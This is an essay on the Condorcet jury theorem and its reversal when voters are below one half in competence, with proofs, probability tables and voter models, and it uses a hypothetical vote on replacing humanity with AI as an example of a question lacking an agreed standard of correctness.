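# The Condorcet jury theorem when average voter competence is below one half, and what it means for a vote on replacing humanity with AI

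## The jury theorem and what it means for a voter to be competent

The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet, uses probability theory to describe how often majority votes are correct. If every voter is 51% likely to pick the correct one of two options, and the voters err independently of one another, a large enough electorate is nearly certain to choose correctly. If every voter is instead 49% likely to be right, the same electorate is nearly certain to choose wrongly. Political theorists have mostly been interested in the first result, because it makes a good argument for democracy, but the second follows from the same mathematics.

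The jury theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct regardless of what the voters think. Each voter chooses one, and the option with more than half the votes wins (an odd number of voters rules out ties). A voter's competence is the probability that the voter picks the correct option. Voters are independent if learning that one of them chose correctly gives no information about whether another did.

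Condorcet assumed that all voters have the same competence, but real voters differ. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) showed that what matters in a large electorate is average competence, the mean of the voters' competences on the question being decided. As the electorate grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches one if average competence is above one half, and zero if it is below. The second result is the reversal, and its proof needs little more than the arithmetic of coin tosses.

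### Why one percentage point is enough

A voter who is right 51% of the time is like a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, with heads standing for a correct vote. In 100 tosses, the coin should land heads about 51 times, but chance typically moves the count by about five in either direction, so tails often comes out ahead. In 10,000 tosses, the expected count is 5,100, which is 100 above half, and chance typically moves it by only about 50. In a million tosses, the expected count is 10,000 above half, and chance typically moves it by about 500.

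The cushion grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while luck grows only with its square root (for n tosses of a coin with bias p, the typical size of luck is the square root of n × p × (1 − p)). With enough tosses, even a very thin cushion therefore outgrows luck. This follows the law of large numbers, which says that the share of heads settles on the coin's bias as the number of tosses grows. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) sketches a proof that uses the same reasoning. As the number of voters grows, the share of correct votes converges on the voters' competence, so if competence is above one half, the chance that more than half the votes are correct goes to one. A coin that lands heads 49% of the time is a 51% coin with its faces swapped, so by the same argument its chance of landing heads on more than half the tosses goes to zero.

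For an exact figure, take n voters of competence p and add up the chances of every outcome in which a majority is right. The chance that exactly h voters are right is C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), where C(n, h) counts the ways of choosing which h voters they are. With three voters at 51%, all three are right 13.3% of the time and exactly two are right 38.2% of the time, so the majority is right 51.5% of the time. Three voters barely improve on one. Larger numbers do much better, or much worse:

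| Number of voters | Chance of a correct majority at 51% competence | Chance at 49% competence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 100,001 | above 99.9999% | below 0.0001% |

For a very large electorate, I think this is close to a tautology. Average competence is then roughly the share of people who will vote correctly, and the majority is right when most people are right.

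If voters judge independently and each is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be right. Adding voters never helps when each is more likely to be wrong.

The theorem's independence assumption is demanding. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but voters who never meet can still hear the same witness. If the witness lies, the lie can mislead them all, so learning that one of them erred raises the probability that the others did too. The usual fix is to hold the shared influences fixed and assume that, given the same testimony and news coverage, one person's vote carries no further information about another's. Competence must then be judged given those same influences, some of which mislead most of the people exposed to them. This is one way that reasonable voters can have a competence below one half.

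### What Condorcet was worried about

Condorcet asked under what conditions the majority decision of an assembly or tribunal is probably true, as the historian Keith Baker put it in a passage that Owen and colleagues quote. He wrote that early societies adopted majority rule to keep the peace, by giving authority to those who already had the force, and not to avoid error. A modern state has an interest in using force only behind true decisions, so it needs rules that give it good reason to believe its decisions are true. Condorcet also wanted numbers, and *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* (Daston, 2007) opens with the one he calculated for criminal trials, where a just society should be sure of a conviction to a probability of 144,767/144,768.

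Condorcet also warned that a very numerous assembly cannot consist of very enlightened men, and that its members will probably combine much ignorance with much prejudice on many subjects. Because some of those subjects may be very important, he argued, it can be dangerous to give a democratic constitution to an unenlightened people. He added that pure democracy would suit only a people far more enlightened, and far freer of prejudice, than any known from history. *Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie* (Peyre, 2017) reproduces the passage in French.

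Of Condorcet's two complaints about voters, ignorance and prejudice, prejudice is the more serious. A voter who is merely ignorant has to guess, and a guesser is right half the time. To do worse than that, a voter must be pulled towards the wrong answer, and prejudice does this. Daston explains that by prejudice Condorcet meant false beliefs that authority instils and people then hold passively. His remedy, as Lukes and Urbinati describe in their *Editors' Introduction* to his political writings, was public education, which fits the mathematics. Urken, in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, finds that Condorcet says throughout the *Essai* that the enlightenment of the voters matters more than any other feature of a voting system.

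Few people took this up. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Concorcet, Marquis de*, Condorcet was considered a mediocre mathematician for a century and a half after his death. Feldman, in *Condorcet et la mathématique sociale*, notes that his proposal for a mathematics of society received little attention in the nineteenth century. The reappraisal began around 1950 with Georges-Théodule Guilbaud and the Scottish economist Duncan Black. Owen and colleagues describe the jury theorem as "lost" for most of the twentieth century and refer readers to Black's 1958 book for its rediscovery. More people still cite the original than read it. It runs to 495 pages, and Urken could find no complete English edition.

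### Competent at what?

In the jury theorem, a voter's competence is the probability that they pick the correct answer to a particular question with two possible answers, one correct and one not. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defines it this way in his part of Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*. Competence in this sense is not a fixed trait like height, because the same person's competence varies with the question.

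The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from criminal trials. A judge may be right far more often than wrong across all guilty-or-innocent decisions, but wrong more often than right when the witnesses seem honest and are lying. To use invented numbers, suppose the judge is right in 80% of ordinary cases and 20% of cases with convincing liars, and that one case in ten is of the second sort. The judge is then right 74% of the time overall, but that figure is a poor guide to how the judge will do in a case with convincing liars. If a thousand such judges decided by majority and erred independently within each sort of case, they would be right about 90% of the time, because they would get nearly every ordinary case right, but they would almost certainly get any given case with convincing liars wrong. Condorcet's essay discusses voters whose chance of being right varies from one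 decision to the next, though Baker's partial English translation leaves out the summary of that discussion.

A competence of one half doesn't measure intelligence, because a brilliant person with no relevant information scores one half on a yes-or-no question, as does a fool who picks at random. Someone who scores 20% does provide information, but only someone who knew that score could use it to be right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. One half is the chance level only because there are two options. With several options and a plurality vote, a large group can find the correct one even when each voter picks it less than half the time, provided each voter is more likely to pick it than any particular wrong one.

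The wording of a question can also move a voter's competence from above one half to below it. Condorcet held that people are more likely to be right than wrong only on what he considered elementary questions. "Is Anne a better candidate than Ben?" is elementary, but "Is Anne the best of the three?" combines two comparisons. Suppose Anne is the best, and a voter gets each comparison right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The same voter gets both right only 36% of the time, and so will usually deny that Anne is the best.

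Voters with the same ballot paper may also be answering different questions. The philosopher David Estlund makes this point about Rousseau's dislike of political factions. A choice between two policies does not by itself express a judgment, because a voter may choose a policy as being in the common interest or as being in their faction's interest, and one of these can be true while the other is false. If some voters judge the common interest and others judge their faction's interest, Estlund argues, the vote does not pool their wisdom and the theorem does not apply.

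### Whether there is anything to be right about

Many readers will object that political questions are not like verdicts. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but whether to spend more on hospitals depends partly on what matters and how much, and there may be no fact about that for a majority to find. If so, no voter has any competence on the question, high or low, and the theorem doesn't apply.

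Condorcet would not have been troubled by the question of whether moral judgments can be correct. Lukes and Urbinati describe him as what philosophers now call a moral realist, someone who thinks that moral judgments are true or false independently of opinion. But the theorem requires much less than moral realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it needs only a standard of correctness that does not depend on who votes, how they deliberate, how the ballots are counted or any other part of the voting process. People can even invent the standard, provided they do so before the vote. For example, a society that has already agreed on what makes a tax system fair can vote on whether a bill meets that standard, and the result can be wrong.

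The reply fails when the vote itself determines the correct answer. If the right colour for a clubhouse is whichever colour most members vote for, the majority cannot be wrong, so the reversal cannot happen. Scholars disagree about whether Rousseau thought all legislation was like this. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) argues that he took majority opinion to constitute the general will, which would mean the theorem does not apply to his theory, whereas Estlund reads him as asking voters for their opinion on a fact that is independent of the vote.

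The objection does not refute the theorem, but anyone who applies the theorem has to name the standard for a correct vote, and in politics people often don't. A presidential election could be about who would best promote the public good or about who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. The same ballot can be correct by one standard and mistaken by the other, and the same electorate's average competence can be above one half by the first standard and below it by the second.

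### A vote on replacing humanity

A binding vote on whether AI should replace humanity would have the form the theorem requires, with two options and a simple majority. It would also be large, and with a billion independent voters, average competence of 49.99% would be enough to make the wrong result almost certain.

A vote on replacing humanity with AI has no agreed standard of correctness. "Correct" might mean best for the people alive at the time, or best for every being that can fare well or badly, including the AI systems if they are such beings. A yes could be a catastrophe by the first standard and right by the second. The theorem doesn't help in choosing between these standards. It doesn't favor yes or no either, because an electorate with average competence below one half would choose the wrong answer, whichever that was. If someone fixes a standard before the vote, there is a fact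 about whether average competence on this question is above or below one half. A good record on taxes, wars and presidents does not settle which it is, and it is unclear whether anyone could find out before the count.

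## Proofs that a large electorate below one half almost certainly errs

The reversal follows from the jury theorem by exchanging the words "right" and "wrong". Take an odd number n of independent voters, each of competence p. The chance of a correct majority is the sum of the binomial terms for every number of correct votes above half:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), for h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

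Now relabel the votes, so that every wrong vote counts as right and every right vote as wrong. The voters behave exactly as before, but under the new labels each of them has competence 1 − p. An odd number of votes cannot tie, so a correct majority under the old labels is the same event as an incorrect majority under the new ones, and

P(n, p) = 1 − P(n, 1 − p).

If p is below one half, then 1 − p is above it, so by the jury theorem P(n, 1 − p) approaches one as n grows. P(n, p) therefore approaches zero.

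Anyone who uses the theorem to defend majority rule must also accept the reverse result, since the two share every assumption except whether voter competence is above or below one half. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, call the reversal the sting in the theorem's tail and report that it has long made democratic theorists wary of relying heavily on the theorem. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, uses the same swap in a more general setting and concludes that majority rule can be "an almost perfect disaster".

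When voters are equally competent, the chance of a correct majority falls at every step on the way to zero. Suppose a group of 2m − 1 voters takes on two more. The newcomers can change the result only if the original group splits m to m − 1 and both of them join the losing side. If the original majority was right, they spoil it by both voting wrongly, and the chance of all this is C(2m − 1, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(m + 1). If the original majority was wrong, they rescue it by both voting correctly, and the chance of that is C(2m − 1, m) × p^(m + 1) × (1 − p)^m. The rescues minus the spoilings come to

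C(2m − 1, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^m × (2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below one half. The best electorate of such voters is a single voter, and a committee of three is already worse.

The symmetry also makes the result of a vote hard to interpret. When 60% of a large electorate vote yes, average competence was about 60% if yes is correct and about 40% if no is correct. Goodin and Estlund point this out and suggest that it makes the problem more tractable, because one can ask which number is more believable for the question being voted on. Someone who thinks well of their fellow citizens may find it hard to believe that those citizens are right only 30% of the time, and so may trust a 70–30 result more than a 50.1–49.9 one. Goodin and Estlund leave open whether this good opinion is justified. The count can't justify it, because it fits both hypotheses equally well.

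### How many voters it takes

The formula gives these chances of a correct majority for voters of four different competences:

| Number of voters | Competence 49.9% | 49% | 45% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 49.7% | 47.3% | 36.7% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 49.2% | 42.0% | 15.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,001 | 47.5% | 26.3% | 0.08% | under 1 in a billion |
| 10,001 | 42.1% | 2.3% | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |
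| 100,001 | 26.4% | about 1 in 8 billion | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |
| 1,000,001 | 2.3% | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion | under 1 in a billion |

At 40% competence, a hundred voters are enough to make a wrong majority very likely. At 49.9%, ten thousand voters do only a little worse than a coin toss, and a wrong majority becomes very likely somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million voters. When competence is ten times closer to one half, it takes a hundred times as many voters to produce the same probability of error, so the majority has the same 2.3% chance of being right with 10,001 voters at 49% as with 1,000,001 voters at 49.9%.

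Goodin and Estlund give a majority of 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time a 69% chance of being correct, and a majority of 10,000 a 99.97% chance, citing a 1964 article by the political philosopher Brian Barry. The formula in their first note gives about 73% and 97.7%. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated 73.7% for 1,001 voters, which agrees with the formula. The error matters more when average competence is below one half than when it is above. The mistaken figure implies that a majority of 10,000 voters who are each right 49% of the time has about a 0.03% chance of choosing correctly, when the actual chance is more than 2%.

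### Voters of unequal competence

The proof that Owen and colleagues gave for voters of unequal competence is long, because it works out which arrangement of competences gives the best and the worst chance of a correct majority for each possible average. A quicker route is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, applies it to voters of equal competence, and it works just as well for unequal ones. If average competence is one half minus d, then

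chance of a correct majority ≤ exp(−2nd²).

The proof needs only high-school algebra. Let S be the number of correct votes among n voters, and let s be any number greater than one. If a majority is right, S exceeds n/2, so s^S exceeds s^(n/2). The probability that a positive quantity exceeds a given level is at most its average divided by that level. The chance of a correct majority is therefore at most the average of s^S divided by s^(n/2).

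Because the voters are independent, the average value of s^S is a product with one factor for each voter. For a voter of competence pᵢ, the factor is 1 − pᵢ + pᵢs. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are all equal, so putting the average competence a in place of every pᵢ can only raise the bound. Setting s = (1 − a)/a, which is greater than one because a is below one half, then turns the whole expression into

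(4a(1 − a))^(n/2).

With a = 1/2 − d, the quantity inside the brackets is 1 − 4d², which is at most exp(−4d²). Raising this bound to the power n/2 gives exp(−2nd²).

The bound can be well above the true probability of a correct majority. For 10,001 voters with an average competence of 49%, the bound is 13.5%, while the true probability is 2.3% if every voter's competence is 49%. But the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. It falls below one in a million with about 700 voters averaging 40%, 69,000 averaging 49%, or 6.9 million averaging 49.9%. With a billion voters averaging 49.99%, it is about two in a billion.

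Chebyshev's inequality, an older and cruder bound, gives an even shorter proof than the one above, although Owen and colleagues, who mention a suggestion to use it, doubt that such a proof would be straightforward. The variance of the number of correct votes is at most n/4, and a correct majority requires that number to be at least nd above its expected value, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of a correct majority is at most 1/(4nd²). Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, argue in much this way for voters above one half. For 10,001 voters averaging 49%, the bound is 25%, which is weak, but it goes to zero as n grows with d fixed.

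Neither proof requires the voters' competences to follow any particular pattern, such as the symmetric distribution around the average that Goodin and Estlund say is necessary. That condition would be hard to check, and real electorates would often fail it. An electorate could consist of a few experts and many slightly misinformed people, or of two hostile camps, and only the average would matter for the limit.

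Variation in competence among voters makes the reversal worse, except when the average is very close to one half. Owen and colleagues found that, for a given average, a correct majority is most likely when all voters are equally competent, provided the sum of their competences falls short of half the number of voters by roughly 0.4 or more. With 101 voters averaging 49%, the shortfall is about one, so the 42% in the table is the highest chance of a correct majority that any such electorate can have.

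Two electorates with the same average competence can have different chances of choosing correctly. Suppose each has 101 people. If everyone in the first has a competence of 48.5%, the majority is right about 38% of the time. If 49 people in the second are always right and 52 are always wrong, the average is the same, but the majority is never right. When average competence is below one half, the majority is right only if more people than expected happen to vote correctly, which is impossible in the second electorate because every vote is fixed.

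The reverse holds when average competence is above one half. Chance variation in the vote then makes error more likely, and variety in competence helps by reducing that variation. In *More, better or different?*, Arrhenius and Markström (2024) warn against reading too much into this. An unequal jury with the same average competence as an equal one must have some members who are better than average, and Arrhenius and Markström argue that those members produce the benefit. They also state the result without restricting the size of the group, and in that form it is false.

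### Small groups that escape

A majority of three voters with competences 0.72, 0.72 and 0 is right more often than not, even though their average competence is 0.48. The third voter is always wrong, so the majority is right only when the other two are both right, which happens with probability 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.5184. If all three voters had competence 0.48, the majority would be right only 47% of the time.

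Three voters with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 have an average competence of 0.52. The majority is wrong when both of the weaker voters are wrong, which again has probability 0.5184, so it is right 48.16% of the time. Three voters with equal competences of 0.52 would be right about 53% of the time. This is a counterexample to Arrhenius and Markström's unrestricted claim that unequal voters do at least as well as equal ones when average competence is above one half.

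Owen and colleagues give both of these examples and another pair with five members. Competences of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0 average 0.48 and produce a correct majority 51.2% of the time, while competences of 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 average 0.52 and produce one 48.8% of the time. Both pairs follow the same pattern, which applies only when the average is close to one half. A group just below one half does best when a bare majority of members holds all the competence and the rest have none. If the average is just above one half, the group does worst when a bare minority is always right, because those members are one vote short of a majority. Further from one half, equal competence is best for a group below it and worst for a group above it.

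How far below one half can a group's average be if its majority is still to be right more often than not? Owen and colleagues show that the average, a, must satisfy

(2na/(n + 1))^((n + 1)/2) > 1/2.

This means an average above 47.1% for three voters, 47.6% for five, 49.81% for 101, and 49.98% for 1,001. In a large electorate, the sum of the competences can fall short of half the number of voters by at most about 0.19.

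Even then, competence has to be distributed in a bizarre way. The 101 voters at 49.81% would have to consist of 50 who are always wrong and 51 who are each right about 98.65% of the time, so the majority would be right only if all 51 were. Such exceptions can matter for a panel of three judges, but they give no reason to expect an electorate of millions to decide correctly.

### Averages at or near one half

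If average competence is exactly one half and all voters are equally competent, the majority has a 50% chance of being correct at any group size. If competence varies between voters, Owen and colleagues proved that the chance can be anywhere from about 39% to about 61% in a large group, and that this range doesn't shrink to 50% as more voters are added.

The upper figure comes from the same trick as before. Let (n − 1)/2 voters be always wrong and give each of the remaining (n + 1)/2 a competence of n/(n + 1), which makes the average exactly one half. The majority is right only if every one of the good voters is right, and the chance of that is

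(n/(n + 1))^((n + 1)/2).

This approaches e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, as n grows. Each good voter is very unlikely to err, but there are so many that the chance that at least one errs stays near 39%. Swapping right and wrong gives the lower figure.

An average of exactly one half would be a remarkable coincidence. A more interesting case is an average that stays below one half but approaches it as the electorate grows, for instance because a wider franchise brings in people who are closer and closer to guessing. The additional voters then strengthen the reversal, while the smaller gap between the average and one half weakens it.

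The expected shortfall in correct votes stays in proportion to the random variation when the gap between competence and one half shrinks like one over the square root of the number of voters. Suppose that n voters each have competence 1/2 − c/√n, where c is a fixed positive number. The expected number of correct votes is then c√n short of half, and the standard deviation is about √n/2, so the shortfall is about 2c standard deviations however many people vote. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the number of correct votes approaches a bell curve as n grows. The chance of a correct majority therefore approaches Φ(−2c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

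This limit is 42% for c = 0.1, 16% for c = 0.5, 2.3% for c = 1 and about 0.003% for c = 2. All four limits are above zero, although every voter in these electorates has a competence below one half.

Berend and Paroush made this an exact condition for the optimistic half of the theorem. A majority becomes certain to be right if and only if (average competence − 1/2) × √n grows without limit. Swapping "right" and "wrong" shows that a majority becomes certain to be wrong if and only if (1/2 − average competence) × √n grows without limit. The condition applies as long as some fixed proportion of the voters are neither almost always right nor almost always wrong, and Berend and Paroush remark that it is hard to imagine an electorate where this fails. They do construct one, in which nearly everyone is either always right or always wrong, and the first group stays slightly larger than the second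 however many voters are added. Its majority is always right even though its average competence falls towards one half.

By the same condition, the reversal can hold even when average competence approaches one half, provided it does so slowly enough. For example, suppose voters join one at a time and, from some point on, the competence of the voter in position i is below one half by 1/i^(1/4). The ten-thousandth voter then has a competence of 40% and the hundred-millionth 49%. The average rises towards one half, but the probability that the majority is wrong still approaches one.

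A large electorate may not be almost certain to err even when every voter is below one half. Paroush (1998), in *Stay away from fair coins*, found the corresponding case for voters above one half, where a large majority is not almost certain to be right. The proof uses an earlier result that the best way to combine votes is to give each a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's competence. If one voter's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined, the best rule is to follow that voter and ignore the rest. Paroush constructed an infinite sequence of voters, all above one half, whose weights shrink so fast that the later ones never add up to more than the first. If the first voter is right 80% of the time, no majority of these voters, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time.

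Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" gives an infinite sequence of voters who are all below one half, yet whose majority is right at least 20% of the time. The majority's chance of being right approaches 50% as the number of voters, n, grows, because the voters' combined shortfall from one half is finite while the random variation in the vote count grows with √n.

Paroush took his example as a reason to exclude people who are close to guessing from voting, and mentioned hospitalised psychiatric patients, the young, and students on academic committees. I think the mathematics gives this very little support, since people who guess add noise, which is harmless in a large electorate unless nearly everyone else is guessing too. In an electorate below one half, the noise even makes a wrong decision less likely.

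For an electorate of a given size, the edge case mainly shows how close to one half competence must be for the outcome to be uncertain. If n equally competent voters are within 1/√n of one half, the chance of a correct majority is between 2.3% and 97.7%. Outside that band, the outcome is practically settled. The band extends a tenth of a percentage point on either side of one half for a million voters, and about 0.003 of a percentage point for a billion. Correlated votes widen the band, because people who err together supply less information than the same number of independent voters.

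There is an argument that the average would land in so narrow a band by chance. Romaniega Sancho supposes that nothing is known about the voters and treats each one's competence as an independent random draw from a distribution with a mean of one half. If, for example, each competence is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one, the sum of the competences typically differs from n/2 by about 0.29√n, and the chance variation in the votes for given competences is about 0.41√n. Both grow at the same rate, so neither becomes negligible beside the other. Romaniega Sancho proves that in this model the majority almost surely fails to become reliably right, and by symmetry it almost surely fails to become reliably wrong. If the mean of the distribution is even slightly below one half, the majority almost surely becomes reliably wrong as the electorate grows.

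This result depends heavily on drawing each voter's competence separately. Romaniega Sancho notes that if all voters share a single unknown competence, equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one, the jury theorem holds with probability one half. Its reversal also has probability one half, and the borderline case of competence exactly one half has probability zero. For a question on which most people have heard the same arguments, the shared model seems closer to the truth. Under that model, a large electorate is either almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong, and someone who knows nothing about the voters can't tell which.

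### More than two options

List and Goodin proved that when there are more than two options and the one with the most votes wins, a large electorate almost certainly picks the correct option if voters are more likely to choose it than any single wrong one. As the electorate grows, each option's vote share approaches the probability that a voter chooses it, so the option voters are most likely to choose gets the most votes.

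A voter who is better than chance at choosing between two options is more likely to choose the correct one than the wrong one, but with four options the same voter can be more likely to choose a particular wrong option. Goodin and Estlund give an example in which each voter has a 0.3 chance of choosing the correct option, which is better than the 0.25 of a random guess, but a 0.4 chance of choosing one of the wrong options and a 0.15 chance of choosing each of the other two. In a large electorate, the most popular wrong option wins with about 40% of the votes, while the correct one gets about 30%.

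Hoeffding's inequality also bounds the chance that the correct option wins. If every voter is more likely to choose the same wrong option than the correct one, by a margin θ, that chance is at most exp(−nθ²/2) with n voters. In the example θ is 0.1, so the correct option has less than a 1% chance with 1,001 voters and practically none with 10,001.

With k options and voters who share the same probabilities, a competence above one half is always enough in a large electorate, because no wrong option can match it. A competence below 1/k is never enough, because at least one wrong option must then have a probability above 1/k. Between 1/k and one half, the result depends on how the errors are spread. At a competence of 0.3 with four options, voters whose errors scatter evenly give each wrong option about 0.23, and the correct option wins. If their errors concentrate on one tempting answer, the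 correct option loses. One would expect ignorance to scatter errors, and prejudice or a shared misleading source to concentrate them.

List and Goodin's calculations show that convergence can be slow when the options are close. If each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.40 and the other two with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, 69% with 101 and 96.5% with 1,001. If a wrong option has the 0.40 probability and the correct one has 0.35, the same percentages apply to that wrong option, and the electorate converges on it. When the probabilities are 0.34 for the correct option and 0.33 for each of the others, the correct option wins outright only 49% of the time even with 1,001 voters.

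Asking voters to rank the options doesn't necessarily help. To compare plurality voting with ranked methods, List and Goodin assume that voters fill each place in their ranking with the same relative probabilities as their first choice. A voter in the four-option example then ranks the correct option above the popular wrong one with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. Because this is below one half, the correct option would almost certainly lose a head-to-head vote between the two in a large electorate, as in the ordinary two-option case.

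Whoever writes the ballot often decides how many options it has. List and Goodin quote the political scientist William Riker, who observed that politics usually offers many options and that how they are reduced to two determines which two people vote on. Suppose that the correct answer to a replacement vote is no, and that 45% of a large electorate votes no. On a yes-or-no ballot, no loses. If the ballot instead offers two rival plans for replacing humanity alongside no, and the yes voters split 30% to 25% between them, no wins with the same 45%. The voters are no more competent than before, and the same split would have defeated yes if yes had been correct.

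## Models of how reasonable voters fall below one half

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that a person can easily do worse than a coin flip, which is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. People hold more or less systematic views, and someone with a bad system of views can be wrong on one issue after another. If the people of some time and place were systematically racist, Estlund writes, it would be no surprise if a coin did better than they did on political questions about race.

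The objection holds for voters who are merely ignorant, but prejudice pulls voters towards the wrong answer, and misleading shared evidence can do the same to sensible people. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The economists never speak to one another, but they all look at the same balance sheets, and if these make the banks look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will answer wrongly. A mistaken assumption that they all learned as students would have the same effect. Very few economists actually predicted that the banking crisis of 2008 would lead to a major recession in 2009.

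Even a small tendency to copy someone who is wrong can bring reasonable voters below one half. Suppose that voters judging alone are right 60% of the time, but that each has a one in five chance of copying a well-known commentator instead, and the commentator is wrong. A voter is then right only by judging alone and correctly, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the general limit in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, drawing on 1989 work by Philip Boland and colleagues. Voters who are right with probability p on their own stay above one half only if they copy with a probability below 1 − 1/(2p). For voters at 60% the limit is one in six, and for voters at 51% it is about one in fifty.

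Uninformed voters can also fall below one half when they listen to people who have made up their minds. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, model voters who start with no information, alongside a few leaders who never change their position. At each step, one voter consults a randomly chosen voter or leader and either copies that person's view or takes the opposite one. If voters always copy and two out of five leaders back the correct answer, each voter ends up right 40% of the time.

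Voters in this model copy one another, so their votes are heavily correlated and the majority does not become almost certain to err. With two of five leaders on the correct side, the majority of a very large electorate is right about 31% of the time. If the voters listened only to the leaders, they would err independently, and the majority of a large electorate would almost certainly be wrong. Conversation among voters therefore weakens both the theorem's optimistic result, when most leaders are right, and its reversal, when most are wrong. If voters even occasionally take the opposite view, the chance of being right approaches one half for both individual voters and the majority as the electorate grows.

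### Rare signs of the truth

In all of these cases, a false belief or a misleading fact lowers voters' competence below one half. *Rational Incompetence of Voters* (Cato, 2025) shows that this can happen without either. In Cato's model, the world is in state L or state R, which are equally likely beforehand. Policy L is correct in state L and policy R in state R. Each voter independently receives signal A or signal B and knows exactly how likely each signal is in each state. The voter then updates by Bayes's rule and votes for the policy more likely to be correct.

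When the signals are symmetric, so that A is as common in L as B is in R, these voters are above one half in both states, provided the signals carry any information at all. Cato then makes the signals asymmetric:

| | State L | State R |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of signal A | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of signal B | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a voter is right | 30% | 90% |
| Huge majority | almost always wrong | almost always right |

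A voter who receives A should put the probability of L at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, and vote for L. A voter who receives B should put it at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%, and vote for R. Both voters have reasoned correctly from true information. But in state L, 70% of people receive B, so 70% vote for R, the wrong policy.

Averaged over the two states, each of these voters is right 60% of the time, but the majority decision of a very large electorate is right only 50% of the time. A single voter picked at random would therefore do better than the electorate.

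The reversal requires only that most people miss the sign of L when L is true. Suppose a voter sees the sign with probability p in state L and with a smaller probability in state R. Voters who see it vote for L and the others vote for R, so competence in state L is p. If p is below one half, the majority in a large electorate errs in state L, however reliable the sign is. Even if the sign never occurred in state R, so that everyone who saw it knew L was true, the voters who missed it would outvote them.

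Cato gives the example of a person with a fever who, before considering other symptoms, has an even chance of having COVID-19. About 10% of infected people lose their sense of taste or smell, compared with fewer than 1% of other people with fevers. Someone who hasn't lost either should therefore put the chance of infection slightly below one half, at about 48%. If every infected person reasoned this way, 90% of them would conclude that they were not infected. Cato suggests that politics often has the same structure. For instance, a candidate may have dementia, but few voters would get a clear sign of it. Cato also gives the example of using an area's earthquake record to decide whether to build a nuclear plant there, but acknowledges that it fits less well, because everyone sees the same record and the model requires separate signals.

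In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann say that one answer is usually easier to recognise than the other, as when guilt is easier to detect than innocence. This asymmetry alone does no harm, since an electorate that is right 90% of the time in one state and 60% in the other does well in both. Cato's result requires most people to be wrong in the harder state.

Cato concludes that the jury theorem needs voters to have enough signals about every possibility. In Cato's own example, two independent signals per voter would be enough. Anyone with at least one A should then favour L, because one A and one B make L 70% likely. On average, 51% of voters would get at least one A in state L, and 81% would get two Bs in state R, so in a large electorate the majority would be right in either state. Voters need more signals when the informative ones are rarer. With the figures from the COVID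 example, each voter would need seven independent signals, and a second newspaper that repeats the first would not count as another.

Cato also assumes that people vote for the policy they believe in. A voter who cared only about the outcome might not, because a vote changes the result only when the others are tied. Suppose ten other voters all vote sincerely and split five to five. Five of them must have received A, and this split is about 69 times as likely in state L as in state R. Even a voter who received B should then put the odds of L at about 54 to one and vote for L, although B on its own favors R. If about 36% of the people who received B voted for L, competence would be 55% in state L and 58% in state R, and the majority in a large electorate would very probably be right in either state.

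Goertz and Maniquet, in *Condorcet jury theorem*, report that with two alternatives this kind of rational voting typically elects the correct one. They prove that with three it can fail, because in some cases voters rationally follow their own signals and a wrong alternative still wins. Even with two alternatives, this kind of voting seems hard for a real electorate, since voters would have to know the probabilities in the table and settle on roughly the right amount of insincerity. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that a single vote so rarely decides a large election that anyone who cares even slightly about voting honestly will usually do so. For an election with millions of voters, Cato's assumption looks better.

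With more than two possible states, the problem can get worse. Another of Cato's examples has three equally likely states, L, M and R, but still only two signals. Signal A has a probability of 0.7 in L, 0.6 in M and 0.3 in R. Voters who receive A choose L and voters who receive B choose R, so nobody chooses M and competence in state M is zero.

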